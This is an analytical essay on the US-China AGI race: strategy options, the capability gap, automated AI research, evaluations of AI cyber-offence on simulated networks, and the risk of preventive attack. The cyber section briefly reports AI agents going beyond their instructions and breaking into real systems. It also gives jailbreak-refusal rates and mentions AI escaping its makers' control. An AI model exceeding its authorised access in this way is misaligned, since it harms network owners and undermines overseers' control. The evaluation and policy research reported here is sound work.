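Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires less of a rival. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and prepare to counter whatever military capabilities its adversaries gain from AI. It would not aim to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards.

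Mazarr also proposes resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to MAIM's threats of sabotage. Jackson makes resilience a core element of national AI strategy.

Rideout is attractive because a country can do most of it alone, without trusting China, inspecting its data centres or knowing when AGI will arrive. Resilience also makes delaying a rival less valuable. Suppose a rival has a 0.3 chance of arriving first, there is a 0.4 chance that this would be decisive, and the loss would be 100. The expected loss is 12. Export controls that cut the rival's chance to 0.2 would reduce it by 4. Defences that halved the chance of a decisive result would reduce it by 6, and adding the same controls would then reduce it by only another 2. A government that had prepared well might still want the controls, but it would have less reason to make large sacrifices for them.

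It is hard to know what to prepare for. Stronger networks and better-hidden nuclear forces help against most threats, but nobody can be sure that they would halve the danger from a superintelligence. Fortified data centres might also alarm a rival, as supporters of MAIM warn. Rideout, like restraint, lets the race continue at full speed, so it offers little to people who mainly fear that the AI will escape its makers' control.

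### Proposals for an agreed slowdown

In September 2026 some leaders of frontier AI companies called for AI development to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same.

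Outside evaluators alone do not slow AI developers down. Coordination would, but companies competing for customers have little reason to accept it unless their competitors do, and global cooperation would have to include China. Four months earlier, Anthropic had argued for tighter chip controls so that the United States could negotiate on safety from a position of strength. Chinese officials could reasonably read the two proposals together as a request to slow down while China is behind.

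President Trump rejected the idea, vowing never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues note that his administration is among the critics who say regulation could make America lose its lead. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would reason this way, and the administration's position shows that Katzke and Futerman are far from persuading the people they need to persuade.

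Trump was more willing to talk to China. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The incident channel does not limit what either country may build, but it could be valuable if, for example, one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks without orders, which the victim might otherwise mistake for a deliberate attack.

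### Checking that the other side has stopped

Limits on AI would need verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that satellites can detect. They also propose using whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips, so that anyone cheating would have to evade several checks at once.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think arms control depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, looking closely exposes other secrets. A country may then prefer an arms race to an inspection that reveals its vulnerabilities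 to a rival.

In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI and many people already depend on the technology. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general, but argue that superintelligence would be different because a project to build it would stand out from most civilian AI and nobody would depend on it before it existed. The claim that it would stand out was easier to believe when people imagined a separate government project. If commercial AI companies build superintelligence first, the data centre that trains it may look like the ones that train models for office work, and may belong to the same company.

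Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead of a universal treaty. Leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI look different from civilian AI, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant products, close valuable markets to companies that don't join and help with the cost of complying.

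A cartel could make it less likely that one country mistakes another's cloud service for a weapons programme. It would do little to slow the race, because the system that starts an intelligence explosion might be a civilian one that meets every standard. It could also make defection more rewarding, since a company outside the cartel could attract customers who want AI with fewer restrictions.

Katzke and Futerman rely mainly on fear to enforce limits. They think the prospect of restarting a race that nobody wants may be enough to deter a country from cheating. This works only if others discover the cheating early, because Katzke and Futerman also assume that a country that finished a secret project would have a decisive advantage, and by then it would be too late to punish it.

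Secret projects will also become easier. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 in four years. An agreement that capped the size of data centres would have to keep lowering the cap and would at some point stop working, so governments would have to use the time it gave them, as with export controls.

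### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her essay in the collection that dragging out the race could be the more dangerous course. She worries most about a "pre-AGI zone", in which governments know that something important is coming but can't tell what their rivals have. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through the pre-AGI zone faster would leave less time for a fatal misunderstanding.

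She also thinks AGI could calm crises once it arrived. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade. Each country would keep its own system, but they could agree on common methods for testing forecasts. If rivals reached similar conclusions about where a crisis was heading, they would be less likely to go to war by mistake.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor does. Outside testers used to have months with some new models before release, but in 2025 they typically had a few days to a few weeks. Brundage admits that companies have become better at testing, which explains part of the change.

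Getting through the ambiguous period faster lowers the total risk of war only if it does not raise the annual risk too much. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the total would be about 33 percent over 20 years and about 10 percent over 5 years. But if racing raised the annual risk to 8 percent, the total over 5 years would be about 34 percent, and the country would be no safer. Kreps expects AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long period to shorten. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable task that people now do on them, better and more cheaply. If he is even roughly right, there is little of the period left to shorten.

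Kreps's argument also depends on her assumption that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. She admits that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy, and they are probably right, at least when a country thinks the winner will dominate.

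Even full openness would calm the rivals only if they were close in AI capability, because clear evidence that one was about to pull far ahead could provoke an attack.

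## How long a lead lasts, and whether it grows

Most estimates currently put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and a lead that short decides little by itself. But the argument that frontier AI could be decisive depends on a lead of a few months growing into one worth years of progress once AI takes over AI research, so it matters a great deal whether this has begun.

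### Four months, or eight

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. Researchers therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to about the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The first gap was the longest, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024.

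In a newer comparison, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than it. The average gap was four months, up from three in a study that ended in October 2025. This test is lenient because an open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in just 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. If it has to score higher outright, the gap is six months.

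Government testers have found larger gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of two months. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent on a mathematics competition, close to the 100 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

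Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag almost twofold. It also mentions that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version and so make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model itself.

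The UK's AI Security Institute measured only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

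| Tester | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
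| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The changes from year to year are smaller than the differences between testers' estimates, so the figures can be used to argue either that the gap is closing or that it is widening.

### Kimi K3

After the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as "all but erased". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a general ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3, and Fable 5 37 days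 before. On that ranking, K3 was therefore about six weeks behind.

K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that let the attacker run any code on the target, while K3 turned none. The result is preliminary and rests mostly on one benchmark, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

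The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That is plausible, because the public American models have safeguards against such work, so a company that copied their answers would collect few examples of it. If so, a follower can nearly match the leader in the skills the leader sells to everyone but remain far behind in the ones it withholds, which matter most for a wonder weapon.

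### Why months are a poor unit

An eight-month lead can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 had well over ten times the odds of solving a given task. It would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and about 60 percent of those that DeepSeek's model solves one time in ten.

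A gap in months also gives only the age of the closed model that the follower has just matched, not how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. That matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. Similarly, Epoch's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, and the leaders needed more than eight months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

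Epoch's frontier score has been rising by about 14 points a year. If the leader suddenly doubled that pace to 28 while a follower six months behind stayed at 14, the problem would get worse.

| Time since the leader sped up | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 | 6 |
| 3 months | 10.5 | 6 |
| 6 months | 14 | 6 |
| 12 months | 21 | 9 |
| 24 months | 35 | 15 |

Suppose a leader that is six months ahead doubles its pace while the follower's pace stays the same. For the first six months, the gap in months does not change, because the follower is still working through what the leader did before it sped up. By the end of that period, the gap in capability has doubled. If the follower then doubled its pace too, the gap would stay at six months indefinitely, but each month would represent twice as much progress. Governments that rely on the usual measure, the gap in months,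 would be among the last to notice that a lead had begun to grow.

### What brings followers back

The last big speed-up did not produce a growing lead. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. If American companies alone had known how to build reasoning models, the gap would have grown by about 8 points a year. But four months after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

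R1 was still not as good as the models it imitated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

Followers have managed this with far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three ways a follower might make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

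A shortage of chips may push companies to find better algorithms, and DeepSeek has found some. But researchers need chips to test ideas, and some of the best ideas work better at larger scale. The richest companies can also outbid the others for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for differences in local prices.

Followers can also catch up by copying ideas from published research, gossip or staff who change employers. Just learning that something is possible helps. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But leaders copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models, and researchers move in both directions. Copying also takes time. Even a company that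 knew exactly what its rival had done might need three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime.

Ho finds distillation the most convincing of the three. By one estimate, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, while researchers have used about 4 billion to distill R1 into other models. He guesses that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though not tenfold. It works less well as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 80 percent on one mathematics test, while a distilled model close to its size scored 73 percent and one about a twenty-fifth its size scored 29 percent. Reasoning also requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, and a follower has to supply the compute for that itself.

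Ho concludes that followers probably can't make up the whole tenfold difference. He admits the evidence is thin, and K3 came out three months after he wrote.

Stealing the leader's model would get around most of these limits, since the thief would immediately have all its abilities, including those the owner had kept from customers. But the theft wouldn't provide the next model or more chips. If the stolen model could do AI research, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many copies. Aschenbrenner is right that such a theft could start a second intelligence explosion, but the leader's might still go faster unless the thief kept stealing newer models.

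### What would let a leader pull away

Compute is the most obvious way to widen a lead. Ho thinks the gap in capability between American and Chinese companies has been fairly stable because the overall difference in their compute has not changed much so far. American companies are now building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, and Chinese companies can't legally buy the chips to match them. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. He quotes Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, who said the gap may be "actually widening".

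Leaders can also keep their best models private. This prevents rivals from distilling those models and hides part of the lead from anyone who tests only public ones. If an American company holds back a model for three months and Epoch measures a six-month gap, the real gap could be about nine months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have had more reason to publish theirs because they are trying to win customers from better-known rivals.

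Strategists worry most about automated research, because it would let the leader use its better AI to extend its lead. Buying chips widens a lead only while the leader keeps outspending the follower, whereas automated research could in principle widen it even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

### Whether research has begun to feed on itself

AI is doing a much larger share of AI research than it was a year ago. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to rate the work, so they may be too high.

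Even if Claude does lead 26 percent of the work, the work left to people would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times, too little to transform the pace. The speed-up could be higher because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or lower because supervising it takes up people's time. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI and did not find one. Since Anthropic gains from seeming close to self-improving AI, this negative finding is more believable than the index.

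In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Such a system saves a good deal of labour, but human researchers still limit how fast the work goes.

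Cunningham and others judge in a September 2026 paper that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 5 percent, which then produces another 2.5 percent. If this pattern continues, the total gain levels off at 20 percent. If each improvement instead produced a slightly larger one, progress would keep accelerating until chips or ideas ran short. AI can therefore make a real contribution to research for years without starting an intelligence explosion, but if the loop is already near the threshold for sustained acceleration, a modest increase in its strength could have a large effect.

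Epoch's index supports this judgement so far. Its frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, whereas a self-reinforcing process should have bent it upwards. This is only moderate evidence, because the index covers few unreleased models and companies have been adding chips. AI might also already be compensating for ideas getting harder to find. Still, anyone who claims that the explosion has started has to explain why the public results don't show it.

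The increase in Anthropic's index is a reason not to rely on this for long. If Claude's share grew by another 25 points in the six months after August, Claude would lead half of the company's research by February 2027, and the same crude calculation would then allow research to go twice as fast. Two measurements are a poor basis for a forecast, and the last tasks may well be the hardest to automate. But a government would be unwise to assume that the present gap will develop as it has since 2023.

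### How strategy depends on the answer

Jake Sullivan, who announced the change in American export policy in 2022, and Tal Feldman ask three questions in their *Foreign Affairs* article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*: will AI keep advancing towards superintelligence or level off, can rivals easily copy a breakthrough, and is China really racing for the frontier? Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds, and a policy that suits one can be a mistake in another.

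The evidence above is mainly about copying. Followers have so far copied most advances within four to eight months. If this continues and progress stays steady, the United States will have to keep renewing its lead. The lead is useful for repairing software before dangerous hacking skills become freely available, which is how UK AISI describes the value of the gap, but it is too short for rebuilding an army. Export controls would be worth moderate sacrifices because they help preserve the lead, but gaining another few months would not justify attacking a rival.

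If copying stays easy but progress speeds up, each month of the lead represents more progress, and guarding the leader's models becomes more valuable. A government would then have good reason to spend heavily on security at its AI companies and to let them withhold some models, even if that loses them sales.

Slowing a rival matters most if progress speeds up and followers can't copy it. The months before one country automates its research would then matter far more than any later ones, and a follower that fell behind might never catch up. Under these conditions, *d* in the earlier test, the chance that arriving first is decisive, could be high, but the evidence does not show that the conditions hold.

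### What a self-widening lead would look like

One large jump would not show that a lead had become self-reinforcing. Reasoning models also looked like a jump until DeepSeek copied them. UK AISI saw another in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability it had measured. It warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict how quickly open models will match them. If followers take a year or more, that would be a first warning that the lead is reinforcing itself.

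More convincing evidence would be a frontier that rose by well over 14 points a year on unpublished tests, and kept up that pace for a full year, while followers that had had time to copy the leader's methods did not speed up. The gap in points would then grow every quarter. Analysts would also have to rule out the leader's extra chips as the explanation, because a lead that comes from having more chips stops growing when the rival buys as many.

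The earliest signs of a growing lead would appear inside the companies, in unreleased models and in how much each one sped up work on the next. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might see these signs months before they appeared in public scores. A rival government would have to rely on spies, or guess why an American company had stopped releasing its best work.

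## How close present AI comes to a disabling cyber strike

A disabling cyberattack is the only proposed wonder weapon that anyone can test directly today. Several organisations have measured how well current models break into computer networks, whereas no AI can find submarines through an ocean. The best models improved greatly during 2026. In December, testers reported that two of them could reliably take over a simulated company network with modern defences, though that is still far from disarming a country.

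### What the strike would require

In its narrow version, Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would prevent only retaliation by cyberattack. In the broad version, it would prevent nuclear retaliation too. Either would require four things:

1. The attacker gets into nearly all the relevant networks at once, including isolated ones.
2. The damage lasts until the attacker has achieved its aim, or until the rival gives in.
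3. Before giving the order, the attacker's leaders have good reason to believe that retaliation will fail.
4. The rival does not notice the preparations. If it did, it could disconnect networks, change its software or put its forces on alert.

Even the narrow version is harder than it sounds, because shutting down the rival's defence ministry would not stop its hacking units. A unit can work from a few laptops anywhere in the world, and it may have hidden malicious software in the attacker's networks years earlier.

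### Measured progress in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

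The Last Ones was an easy target because Mythos Preview began with access to the network, faced no human defenders or defensive software, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range that the earlier version had failed, Cooling Tower, which involves computers that control industrial equipment.

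AISI also estimates the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this task length was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

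Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. It is unclear by how much, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits the computation a model may use on each task, which keeps the comparison between models fair but understates what the newest ones can do.

On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened web browser and, separately, to take full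 control of a hardened operating system.

The security company Irregular also tested Astra and was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Either way, a model can reach OpenAI's threshold without coming close to a disabling strike, which would have to defeat nearly all of a rival's important systems, not just many.

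### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from an American security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy did not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run.

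| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to class both models as Critical.

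Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the range was still easier to attack than a well-run network. The range's computers had automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. The software lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same results.

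The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British companies' networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

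### From one network to a country

AI has come closest to meeting the first requirement, access to many networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 10,000 similar attacks would cost about $1.7 million, roughly the price of one cruise missile. If Sulmeyer is right that a shortage of experts has limited cyberattacks, AI could remove that limit quickly. A single unknown flaw in widely used software could also open many networks at once, and Astra has succeeded against a browser and an operating system.

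But all of these range tests began with some access to the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would first have to get into the network, then avoid or outpace its defenders. Fearon would protect nuclear command systems by keeping their computers free of any outside connection, and no published test has required a model to reach a computer isolated in this way. Military networks may also run software that an attacker can't buy and practise on.

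AI agents have also broken into real systems. In several incidents in 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, agents went beyond their instructions during testing.

The tests give almost no evidence about lasting damage. Zero Energy ended when the model gained control of the research network's Windows computers, so it did not show how long the owner would need to recover. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some used by Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine lost communications when it badly needed them, but it kept fighting. Damage to physical equipment could last longer. Cooling Tower comes closest to testing this, but it was a simulation without active defenders.

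The attacker's leaders would also need much more confidence than these results could give them. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. Those runs all attacked the same network, whereas a country has thousands of different ones. An attacker would also have trouble telling whether a network that stopped responding had been disabled or its owner had disconnected it.

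The evidence for a disabling strike is weakest on surprise. In Irregular's short exercises on evading detection, Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time, hardly better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 percent. Astra's lead was much larger in exercises on finding and exploiting flaws, where it succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A country preparing a disabling strike would have to stay hidden in many places at once. Suppose it has to enter 100 networks, and each intrusion has a 2 percent chance of being discovered before the strike. The rival would then have an 87 percent chance of discovering at least one. One discovery might not reveal the whole plan, but it would give the rival's engineers a sample of the attacker's methods to search for in other networks.

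Present AI could make large cyberattacks cheaper and more common long before it could disarm a country. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that Britain should expect an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was best placed to carry one out (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). Such an attack could do great harm and still leave Britain's armed forces able to respond.

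### When both sides have the tool

The same models can also help defenders. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of their research platform for security flaws. AISI says they found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Defenders have some advantages in such a search. They can read their own source code, test their systems openly and write one patch that fixes a flaw in every copy of a program. But someone still has to install the patch, which can take years at power grids and waterworks.

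The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, worries that AI will reveal more flaws than organisations can deal with. In The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, he predicts "quite a painful correction" for those who can't use AI for defence, but expects the country to end up much safer. The NCSC has proposed a "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents look for weaknesses and others respond to attacks as they happen. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea, but warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a mistaken automated response in a hospital or power station could do as much harm as the attack.

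The best time for a disabling strike would be while only one side had the tool. A simple formula gives the length of that opportunity:

Opportunity = rival's delay in getting a similar model + time it needs for repairs − time the attacker needs to prepare

Suppose the rival gets a similar model after five months and needs another three to repair its most important systems, while the attacker needs six months to get into all the networks on its list. The attacker then has two months to strike. If the repairs took only one month, it would have no time to strike. These numbers are invented, but five months is within the range that AISI and others have measured for how far open models lag on cyber tasks.

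The calculation makes the rival's defence look slightly easier than it would be. Repairing a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it, so the rival would also have to search its networks. But it could start closing known flaws and isolating important systems before it had a comparable model.

This gives a government that fears a cyber strike a reason to slow its rival's access to the best models, and a government that wants to launch one a reason to keep flaws secret. OpenAI is instead reporting two previously unknown flaws, which Astra found and used during a test, to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers publish a repair, Chinese users can install it too. A country that fully uses its lead to protect the world's common software cannot also save the same flaws for a surprise attack.

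### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency. The NSA was interested even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute with the company.

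The White House objected when Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 companies. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials worried about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without limiting the government's access. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that compute was "not a constraint". Officials who reserve a scarce capability for the state are treating it as a strategic asset, regardless of their opinion of the company that makes it.

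Washington went further on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by shutting both models off for everyone, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The government cited national security but gave the company no details. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, considers the order an escalation in the use of export controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department withdrew the order 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

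OpenAI chose to sell Astra widely but restrict its most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers and later to more people doing defensive work. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest got past the model itself, though OpenAI has other safeguards that can stop the answer or suspend the user.

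Restricting one company's model does little if a competitor soon has something similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that by June sceptics were pointing to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Both models are American, so Washington could in principle control access to either. But it has only reserved some access for itself, imposed a ban that it withdrew within three weeks, and left most decisions to companies. Officials evidently see these models as valuable to national security, but they have not guarded them as they would a weapon that could disarm China.

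## Whether governments would attack to stop a rival

Unlike withholding chips or switching off a model, attacking a rival's data centres would do physical damage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) study when a government might risk such an attack. They leave aside whether AGI is technically possible and ask how governments would behave if progress towards it continued quickly. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

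### The RAND framework

Their framework has four variables. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, quotes them from RAND's report:

- **The expected shift in power.** Pressure to attack is greatest if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to arrive quickly and to last.
- **How well an attack would work.** A project that depends on a few huge data centres is easier to stop than one spread over many sites.
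- **What an attack would cost.** Between the United States and China, the largest possible cost is nuclear war.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable anyway.** This includes the fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger, even if it never attacks.

The pressure to attack a rival depends partly on how quickly AGI changes the military balance. If companies and armies take many years to absorb it, a country that is behind can expect to catch up and has little reason to attack. If AI improves itself and changes the balance within months, the pressure to attack is much greater.

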